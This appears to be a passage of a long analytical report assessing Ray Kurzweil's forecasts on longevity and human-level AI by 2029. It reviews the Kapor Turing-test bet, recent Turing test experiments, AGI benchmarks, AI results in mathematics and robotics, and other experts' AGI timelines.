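By these figures, medicine was adding less life each year in 2024 than in 2001, although Kurzweil had predicted that the gain would more than double by 2011. Luu argues that the 2001 figure was already too high. Life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from reducing early deaths, which does little to extend the longest lives. Luu also complains that Kurzweil postpones the date by more than a year every year. That was true between 2001 and 2016, when he postponed it by 18 years in 15 years. Since then he has postponed it by only three years in ten, so the date is now getting closer.

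The figure of four months needs some care, because anyone who survives a year gets part of it back even if medicine stands still. Take a man who has ten years left on average and a 5 per cent chance of dying in the coming year, which is roughly the position of an American man in his late seventies. Write e for his remaining life expectancy a year from now if he survives. If those who die do so halfway through the year on average, then

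10 = 0.95 × (1 + e) + 0.05 × 0.5

and e comes to 9.5. He has lived a year and lost only six months, simply by not being one of the people who died. To see what medicine contributes, we have to compare people of the same age in different years.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay predicted that people would be gaining more than a year of life expectancy annually during the 2010s. According to official US life tables, an American aged 65 could expect to live another 19.1 years in 2010 and another 19.6 in 2019, just before the pandemic, a gain of about three weeks a year. In 2023 the figure was 19.5. Life expectancy at birth rose even less between 2010 and 2019, from 78.7 to 78.8 years.

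The United States did worse than most rich countries over this period, but life expectancy gains have slowed elsewhere too. In 2024 the gerontologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. They found that life expectancy was rising more slowly than before, and concluded that radical life extension this century is implausible unless ageing itself can be slowed. In 2025 José Andrade and colleagues forecast the lifespans of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. They projected that life expectancy would rise 37 to 52 per cent more slowly from one birth year to the next than it had before, largely because deaths among young children are already rare.

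That last point explains much of the slowdown. As Ynetnews notes, the large gains in life expectancy in the twentieth century came from vaccines, antibiotics, sanitation and lower infant mortality. Preventing a child's death adds many decades of life, while curing an 85-year-old of one disease adds much less because another usually follows soon.

Kurzweil limits his forecast to people who are diligent about their health and keep up with new treatments. No official life table covers this group, so the claim is hard to test. Careful people live longer on average, but that isn't evidence that their life expectancy is rising faster, which is what escape velocity depends on. Even if we accept his figure of five months a year, the annual gain would have to double about every five years to reach twelve months by 2032. Starting from the three weeks in the US tables, it would have to grow about eighteenfold.

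### Whether AI can break the trend

Kurzweil replies that past trends in medicine are no longer a good guide to its future, because AI is turning biology into an information technology. *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (Kurzweil, 2024), an extract from the 2024 book, gives his main argument. He expects that by the end of the 2020s, simulations of human biology will produce in hours some of the key data on safety and effectiveness that clinical trials take years to produce. A simulated trial could also include far more patients, with a wider range of other illnesses. He accepts that regulators will worry about simulations missing a danger, but thinks they will be persuaded when they see that the technology works.

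Kurzweil told Science Friday that AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program, had predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins in 2022, compared with the roughly 170,000 that people had worked out before. This is a huge advance for biologists, but he exaggerated when he said the program got the shapes exactly right, since its predictions come with varying degrees of confidence. Drug designers also need to know more than a protein's shape, and many drugs fail because they are unsafe or ineffective in people.

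His example of the COVID-19 vaccine shows the same difficulty. In the Barcelona talk he said that "we found the COVID vaccine in two days". Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days in January 2020, but testing it took most of the rest of the year, even though governments were in a hurry and the disease was spreading fast enough to give quick results. Ageing is much slower, so a trial of a drug against it has to run for many years or rely on a short-term marker, and researchers would first need to show that the marker predicts longer life. Simulations could eventually replace some of this work, but only after researchers have checked them against results from real patients.

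AI-designed drugs have reached human trials. In 2025, the company Insilico Medicine and its collaborators published results for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose both the molecule and the protein it acts on. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 less. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a small, short trial for one disease and is not evidence about lifespan.

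Research on ageing itself is further behind. Ynetnews reported in 2026 that most of it was still limited to cell studies, animal experiments or preliminary work in people. One approach is partial reprogramming, an attempt to return damaged cells to a younger state. Many researchers working on it target particular diseases of old age rather than general rejuvenation.

Other optimists are less confident about the date. Switzer's *Legendary futurist predicts the ‘end of ageing’* reports that the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey gives about even odds of reaching escape velocity by the mid-to-late 2030s, and that the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050. To transform life expectancy by 2032, treatments would probably have to be in large human trials by now. The forecast will very likely fail unless AI speeds up testing as well as discovery within the next few years.

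### What a past record can say about 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's score fell from 42 per cent for predictions ten years ahead to 24 per cent for those twenty years ahead. This decline is a poor reason to give the 2029 forecast, made thirty years ahead, an even lower chance, because the averages mix very different subjects, and his mistakes about virtual reality are weak evidence about AI. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses his 1999 forecasts as one of five case studies, and starts by sorting predictions into types before judging them. By that approach, the 2029 forecast should be judged by his record on similar forecasts, but there are too few of those to give a reliable percentage.

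His record is more useful as a warning that his dates may be too early. If he is generally right but ten years early, the 2029 forecast would come true in 2039. If things generally take twice as long as he expects, the thirty years he allowed in 1999 would become sixty, and the date would be 2059. Armstrong suggested checking the predictions for 2019 again in 2029 and 2039 to see whether either pattern holds. Some will probably come true late and others never will, so adding the same delay to all of Kurzweil's dates would be a mistake.

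The attention paid to the 2029 forecast also reflects a selection effect. Kurzweil made hundreds of predictions, and people now quote this one because AI has advanced so far. Even with a poor method, someone who made that many would probably have a few that looked prescient 25 years later. This is less of a problem than it would be for an obscure remark, because he bet money on the forecast in 2002 and has repeated it ever since.

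In 1999, Kurzweil's record and his theory were most of the evidence anyone had for judging his 2029 forecast. People can now test AI systems directly, and the results should count for far more than how accurate he was about keyboards and intelligent roads. His record is a stronger reason to doubt the 2045 forecast, because merging minds with AI depends on neuroscience, nanotechnology and medicine, and his predictions in all three fields have repeatedly been too early.

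## Tests of whether AI matches people

AI has passed short Turing tests and surpassed the best people in mathematics. Nobody has yet tried it on the much longer test in Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor. It is clearly weak at learning from experience and controlling a body. Kurzweil has used more than one standard, and how close his 2029 forecast is to coming true depends on which one we use.

In a June 2024 interview with *The Guardian*, Kurzweil set a higher standard than the Turing test. He defined human-level intelligence as matching the most skilled people in a field, and said AI would do this in most respects by 2029. He allowed a few more years for the hardest skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. He defined AGI as AI that can do everything any human can do, only better, and expected it to arrive at the same time as human-level intelligence.

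### The bet with Mitch Kapor

The bet is the only version of the forecast with written rules. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet.

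*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the procedure for the test. Each trial has three judges, one computer and three human "foils", who try to seem as human as they can. Every judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours per trial. A full session has at least three trials, or at least 72 hours of interviews. A committee of three picks the judges and foils. One member represents Kurzweil, one represents Kapor, and those two agree on the third. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation, and all the candidates may invent their life stories.

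At least two of the three judges must then call the computer human. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils. For example, if the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 4, its median is 3, and it meets the second requirement if at least two foils have medians of 3 or less.

This pass mark is reasonable for a machine the judges can't tell from a person. Such a machine would have somewhat better than even odds in the ranking, because ties count in its favour. If each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, any computer that passes the ranking will also pass the vote on whether it is a machine.

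The rules don't specify how many of the three trials a computer has to pass. A computer with a 60 per cent chance of passing each trial would have a 94 per cent chance of passing at least one, but only a 22 per cent chance of passing all three. The committee will have to choose the number, and its choice could decide who wins.

The committee also has discretion in choosing the judges. Three people who study language models professionally would be much harder to fool than three randomly chosen people. The rules exclude anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machines, including external computers, so a judge couldn't paste a suspicious answer into another AI to check it.

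The bet was still open in late 2026. Either man can request an early session if he pays for it, but the Long Now Foundation does not have to hold more than two before the final one in 2029. The lack of a result so far is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do. In October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85 per cent, in response to a question about the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020).

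In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the program lacking and published a transcript of his conversation with it. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a program really passed.

### Turing tests since 2025

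The best evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who first released their results in 2025. They used the format Turing described, in which a judge chats by text with a person and an AI at the same time, then decides which is the person. The AI passes if the judges do no better than chance.

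*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Turing test in which the judges were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online survey platform. Each judge had five minutes. The researchers told some of the AI models only that they were in a Turing test. They gave others a detailed persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

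With the persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 persuaded judges that it was the person 73 per cent of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did so 56 per cent of the time. Without it, their rates fell to 36 and 38 per cent respectively. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, got 23 per cent. GPT-4o got 21 per cent, but the researchers never tested it with the persona, so we don't know how well it would have done with it.

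GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is impressive, but it isn't quite what Turing had in mind, because judges who can't tell two candidates apart should choose each about half the time. These judges evidently detected a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer 73 per cent of the time. Llama's 56 per cent is closer to true imitation. The bet gives judges plenty of time, so they might learn what GPT-4.5's persona sounds like and start to recognise it.

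Jones and Bergen also ran a longer version with 205 new participants and 15 minutes per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which judges took for the person 59 per cent of the time. This lead over the human candidates was only marginally significant (Popular AI, 2026, *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*). Llama again scored 56 per cent, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. Tripling the time may have helped judges a little against ELIZA, but it apparently didn't help them against the stronger models.

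The judges may not have used the time well. According to Popular AI, only 12 per cent of them asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Most made small talk, and half the reasons they gave for their verdicts concerned style or the flow of the conversation. In the five-minute games with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, almost a quarter of the verdicts mistook it for a person, which suggests that some judges were not demanding.

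Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) criticize the five-minute experiment in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*. Participants played eight rounds and switched between judging and being judged, which could have confused them. They received no bonus for correct answers. Each judge typically sent a candidate only about four messages. Judges also got worse with practice, though one would expect them to improve.

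To see how much such details matter, Rahimov and colleagues tested one model under two sets of rules. In the simple test, judges chatted for two minutes with one partner, always an AI, and guessed whether it was human. In the stricter test, judges chatted for five minutes with an AI and a person side by side. The judge and the person both earned a bonus if the judge chose correctly. A short quiz screened out people who hadn't read the instructions.

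When the researchers told the model to act human, judges identified it 44 per cent of the time in the simple test and 71 per cent in the stricter one, so changing the rules alone could turn a pass into a failure. Without that instruction, the figures were 68 and 93 per cent. Each group had only 29 to 41 judges, but both differences were statistically significant.

The model in this experiment, Llama 3.2 1B, is small enough to run on a phone. It has about one four-hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the Llama model that Jones and Bergen used, so its results don't show how the best AI would do under the stricter rules. Even so, it did surprisingly well. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes, and this model missed that mark by one percentage point.

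Rahimov and colleagues also cite a trial without a time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, 97 per cent of the time. In another trial, judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten after sessions of about seven minutes on WhatsApp. Both results suggest that careful judges could identify the models of a few years ago, but neither trial tested a model as good as those of late 2026.

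All these experiments are much shorter than the bet requires. The times per candidate in the table assume that judges split their attention equally between the two windows.

| Test | AI | Time per candidate | AI taken for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 2.5 minutes | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 2.5 minutes | 56% |
| Jones and Bergen, longer version | GPT-5 with persona | 7.5 minutes | 59% |
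| Jones and Bergen, longer version | Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 7.5 minutes | 56% |
| Rahimov and colleagues, stricter test | Llama 3.2 1B told to act human | 2.5 minutes | 29% |
| Kapor bet | Not yet held | 2 hours | At least two of three judges must call it human |

Judges in the bet will have 48 times as long with each candidate as judges had in Jones and Bergen's original experiment, and 16 times as long as in their longer version. They will also compare the computer with three people, which makes it easier to learn how much real people vary. However, the rules let the computer's makers give it any persona they like.

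The length of the chat is probably not an obstacle in itself. Two people typing at 40 words a minute would produce fewer than 10,000 words in two hours, and leading models can work with far more text than that at once. But a skilled judge could use the time to expose the computer, for example by teaching each candidate an unfamiliar game and watching how it improves, or by asking again an hour later, from a different angle, about a childhood the computer had invented. Today's best models might well get through this, but the published experiments are too short and too easy to show whether they would.

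Speech is harder for AI than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and the best passed as human in 38 per cent of English judgments and 37 per cent of Chinese ones. Real speakers passed in 87 and 70 per cent. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested, including GPT-4o. The bet allows only text, so a computer could win it without sounding human in speech.

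Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) extended the Turing test beyond conversation in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They ran 72,191 short tests with 37 AI systems. The tasks were holding conversations, captioning images, making word associations, estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where people would look. Judges tried to tell the systems' answers from those of 636 people. The tests measure whether a machine responds like a person, including making a person's mistakes, so the most accurate answer to a question about an image might reveal that it came from a machine.

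### Whether passing means intelligence

The experiments support Kurzweil's point that to pass the test a machine would have to hide some of its ability, but they also weaken his case for using the test to measure intelligence. The persona added nothing to GPT-4.5's knowledge, yet it raised the model's success rate from 36 to 73 per cent. Dolan reports that judges tended to take spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a real person, so seeming less capable helped the models pass.

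Bergen concludes that the Turing test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, he says the traits that persuaded judges are not the kind of problem-solving intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind. He also observes that the models could play a convincing person when people wrote the persona for them, but were less able to work out for themselves what such a person would be like.

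Rahimov and colleagues think a better test could restore the link between passing and intelligence. They would let conversations run longer, use experienced judges, and have the candidates build websites or make presentations. They would also make the human candidate an expert, such as a professional programmer, and let both sides use the internet and other AIs. To seem human in such a test, an AI would need a wide range of real skills. This test would be very different from the one in the bet, which doesn't allow people any help from machines.

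The Kapor bet falls somewhere between the two. In two hours, a good judge should be able to expose a system that has a human manner but no understanding. But an ordinary person who can't write a legal brief or prove a theorem could also pass. If Kurzweil wins in 2029, he will have been right about the Turing test, but we will need other evidence to decide whether AI matches the best people in most fields.

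### Scoring AI against an educated adult

A more direct approach is to list what human minds can do and test each ability separately. Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues did this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability counts for 10 points, so a full AGI would score 100.

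GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
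| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years. At that rate, it would reach 100 in early 2029, which matches Kurzweil's date, but this extrapolation isn't a sound way to confirm his forecast. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and almost all the gain came from abilities that were already improving, while the score for storing new memories stayed at zero.

The zero for long-term memory is the most important number in the table. A language model's knowledge is mostly fixed when its training ends. It can read notes from earlier conversations, but it doesn't learn a job the way a new employee does, getting better every week without rereading everything. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this lack of long-term memory to amnesia, and point out that a system could score 90 without this one ability and still be seriously impaired. They also warn that engineers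 can disguise the problem by giving a model a great deal of text to read each time it runs.

Others may reasonably dispute the equal weights. Employers probably care more about reasoning than about hearing, and a computer that can search perfect records might have less need for human-style memory. The scores also don't measure performance above the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so an AI that solved the hardest open problem in the subject would score no higher in it.

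In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished average from outstanding performance. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks. An "expert" would reach the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a superhuman system would outperform everyone. They rated ChatGPT and similar systems "emerging", the level below competent.

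Kurzweil's Turing test forecast corresponds to roughly the competent level, while his definition of AGI in *The Guardian* corresponds to the top of the scale. AI could take years to get from the competent level to the top, or could get there quickly if the same general methods worked on every kind of task.

### How long a task AI can finish

Exams and chats consist mostly of short questions, but much of a professional's value comes from finishing long pieces of work. METR's measure of task length comes closer to testing this ability. METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The measure is the human working time at which the model succeeds half the time.

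In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues put this length at about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models. METR estimated about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 that August. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours. By the end of the year, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

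The margin of error has grown along with the estimates. For Opus 4.6, METR's 95 per cent interval ran from 6 to 98 hours. Few of METR's tasks took people that long, so when a model succeeded at nearly all of them, the results showed little about where it would start to fail. Writing new tasks is slow and expensive because people have to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes.

A 50 per cent success rate would also be too low for most jobs. At 80 per cent, the length of task GPT-5 could complete fell to about 25 minutes, less than a fifth of the figure at 50 per cent. The people METR timed were also usually new to the code they were working on. In a METR comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems as people who maintained the software. At that rate, a task that takes a contractor 14.5 hours might take a maintainer between one and three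 hours.

The length of the METR tasks that AI can complete is a poor measure of Kurzweil's expert standard, because the tasks are mostly in one field and have clear goals that a computer can score. A lawyer or a manager often has to find out what the client wants, deal with people who disagree, and wait months to learn whether a decision was right. Still, the lengths have increased quickly, and no earlier software could do such tasks at all.

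### Mathematics and robotics in 2026

AI has helped solve a mathematical problem that had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026).

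The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof also establishes the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions. A 76,000-line version followed five days after the first release, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that one as well.

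Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the central problems in theoretical computer science. Many practical problems, such as dividing a network into parts, are so hard that programmers settle for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction (quoted in Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory.

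Moshkovitz's remark counters a common objection, that language models only rearrange what people have already written. The amount of human help is harder to judge. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, though he said Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, another problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from AI, and that their part was to check, simplify and clarify the result.

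AI therefore already meets Kurzweil's expert standard in mathematics, three years early. Mathematics may also be the most favourable field for AI. A computer can check a proof immediately, so the AI can practise and search on an enormous scale without waiting for a person. The results show that AI can reach the top of a very difficult field, but they are weaker evidence about fields such as medicine and politics, where no computer can quickly check an answer.

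Robots are further behind. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks that required a simulated humanoid to move about and handle objects. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Controlling a body at all is a notable achievement for models trained mainly on other things, but their physical skills lag behind the mathematical ability of the same generation of AI, which settled the Unique Games Conjecture.

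Specialised systems do better on narrower jobs. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. This was a proof of concept for one kind of work, and a factory is much more orderly than a home.

Whether any of this matters to the 2029 forecast depends partly on how the forecast is worded. The bet involves only text, and most definitions of AGI cover only mental tasks. But Kurzweil's phrase in *The Guardian*, everything that any human can do, would include plumbing and nursing if taken literally.

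### Whether AGI has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that it does. They point out that we regard ordinary people as generally intelligent because they are competent across many areas, even though nobody is good at everything. They think a machine should be judged the same way, without having to be perfect, know every field, work like a human mind or surpass the best experts. As evidence, they cite the Turing test results and AI's performance in mathematics, science and languages, which few individuals could match.

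This argument has become stronger since it was published in February, because the mathematical results came later. Critics do often ask more of machines than of people. No person could pass an examination in every subject, and most people couldn't contribute anything to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Breadth of skill alone is not enough for an AI to match people. Ordinary people lack most specialist skills, but they can learn new ones, remember what happened last month and carry on with a job for years. An AI that starts each task with the same fixed knowledge, plus whatever notes it can read, lacks something that every healthy adult has. It also fails at unexpected tasks. When a person can do a hard task, we can usually assume they can do easier related ones, but we can't assume this of an AI.

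In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a computer scientist who designs tests for AI, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge and practice. By this measure, a high score in a familiar subject is weak evidence of intelligence if the system needed far more examples than a person would. A defender of today's AI could reply that employers care about what a worker can do, not how much the worker had to study first.

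OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which includes a great deal of physical work. Jensen Huang used a different definition when he said in March that AGI existed. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him about an AI that could build a technology company worth a billion dollars. Huang thought this was already possible, but noted that the company wouldn't have to last, and he gave AI agents no chance of building another Nvidia.

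Most of these people could agree about what AI can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists:

| Standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Passing as human in a short text chat | Met |
| Two-hour interviews under the Kapor bet's rules | Not yet tried |
| General competence of the kind we expect from ordinary people | Met, according to Chen and colleagues |
| All ten abilities of a well-educated adult | GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 in 2025 |
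| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not met, at least for physical work |
| Matching the best people in nearly every field | Exceeded in mathematics, but not in every field |

Even if everyone adopted one definition of human-level AI, people would still disagree about whether notes and search can replace memory, and about how far success in mathematics will carry over to work that is hard to check. These are factual questions that the next few years of using AI at work should help answer.

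Kurzweil thinks critics keep raising the standard for AI. He remarks that an ability seems uniquely human until AI has it, and less impressive afterwards. His example is Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, who said in October 2014 that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest things for a machine to do, and thought it was at least 20 years away. The next month, Google demonstrated a system that could do it, and Poggio then questioned whether the ability was real intelligence.

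He is right about the habit, and some of today's objections will probably look like Poggio's in a few years. But critics sometimes have good reason to drop a test. Experts once took fluent conversation as a sign of general intelligence because only people could manage it, but machines can now converse fluently without having general intelligence. Kurzweil himself has changed his standard from passing a Turing test to having expertise in thousands of fields. He kept the date at 2029, so the change has made his forecast harder to fulfil.

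## What other forecasters expect

Most forecasters used to expect human-level AI decades after Kurzweil's date of 2029. By late 2026 some expected it before 2029, while others still expected it around 2050. They disagree partly because they define human-level AI differently, but even forecasts that use similar definitions can differ by twenty years.

### Kurzweil's account of how opinion changed

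In the 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that until recently, people in the field considered his date extremely optimistic. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence was about 2060. This is probably the survey Katja Grace and colleagues published that year. Their respondents, who answered in 2016, gave a 50% chance of reaching that level within 45 years.

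Kurzweil also cites Metaculus, a forecasting website where anyone can enter a forecast and see the combined result. While he was writing early drafts of his book, the consensus date for human-level AI hovered between the 2040s and the 2050s. By May 2022 it was 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026, which he says put him in the "slow-timelines camp".

Metaculus has two questions about AGI. The Decoder reported that the forecast for the easier one, about "weakly general" AI, had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. On the harder question, the median in early 2025 was April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). By that measure, Kurzweil's 2029 forecast was still slightly optimistic.

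Kurzweil also told Science Friday that his view was once an isolated one. After his 1999 forecast, he said, about a thousand people from around the world came to a conference at Stanford. By his account, everyone agreed that computers would match people, but their average estimate was a hundred years, and nobody thought it would happen within thirty. He didn't name or date the conference or cite published results, so we have only his word for the average. He may mean "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", a public symposium that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised at Stanford in April 2000. That was a panel discussion, which is weaker evidence of expert opinion than a poll.

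Some other forecasts were fairly close to Kurzweil's. Vernor Vinge had already predicted a singularity between 2005 and 2030 (Smith 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). In a survey of four groups of experts from 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 (Müller and Bostrom 2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*). That was one or two decades later than Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI.

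### Forecasts in late 2026

In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of weakly general AI was September 2027. The question requires a single system to pass a Turing test of the kind used in the Loebner Prize, an old chatbot contest, and a test of common sense about ambiguous sentences. The system must also do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The question was still open weeks after AI had settled the Unique Games Conjecture, so the date depends partly on when someone chooses to run all four tests on one system.

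For general AI, the median was November 2030, with a 50 per cent range from March 2028 to October 2036. This question has four requirements:

- passing a two-hour Turing test in which judges can also send images and audio;
- assembling a complicated model car from written instructions, using a suitable robot body;
- averaging at least 90 per cent on the MMLU exam, with at least 75 per cent in every subject;
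- solving at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The model car task makes the Metaculus question on general AI stricter than Kurzweil's text-only bet with Mitch Kapor, and it pushes the forecast date much later. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters thought Kurzweil would probably win the bet, but their median date for general AI was June 2033.

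In the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, 2,778 participants gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 10 per cent chance by 2027. The median date in the previous year's survey was 2060, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and researchers today might well give earlier dates again. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This suggests that they are concerned about the pace, but not necessarily that they expect AGI soon.

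The Forecasting Research Institute, which has a more recent expert forecast, regularly surveys a panel that includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy experts. It also surveys superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, reports that the panel's median date for AGI was 2050 in April and May 2026. AGI was defined as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This is close to Kurzweil's own expert standard, so the gap of about two decades between his date and the panel's median reflects a real disagreement.

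The earliest detailed forecast is from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. One of its methods, described in August 2026, starts with how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace the programmers once it made them about 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so AI could replace them in about May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as an adjusted reading of Anthropic's staff surveys implied, the date would be about November 2027. However, people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the calculation assumes that the gain keeps growing at the same rate.

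Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for most of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly meaning AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress much.

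Heads of AI companies have also given early dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports both predictions.

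Several forecasters remain unconvinced. Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. In October the economist John Quiggin wrote that superhuman AI is "20 years away", like fusion power. The joke about fusion is that it has been 20 years away for generations, so he was declining to give a date, not predicting 2046. The next month, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he thought it a bit more plausible that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, than that it would take over the economy, but he added that nobody could tell for sure.

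| Forecaster | Event | Median or stated date | When forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | By 2029 | 1999, repeated in 2026 |
| Musk | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Late 2024 |
| Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | January 2025 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 | November 2026 |
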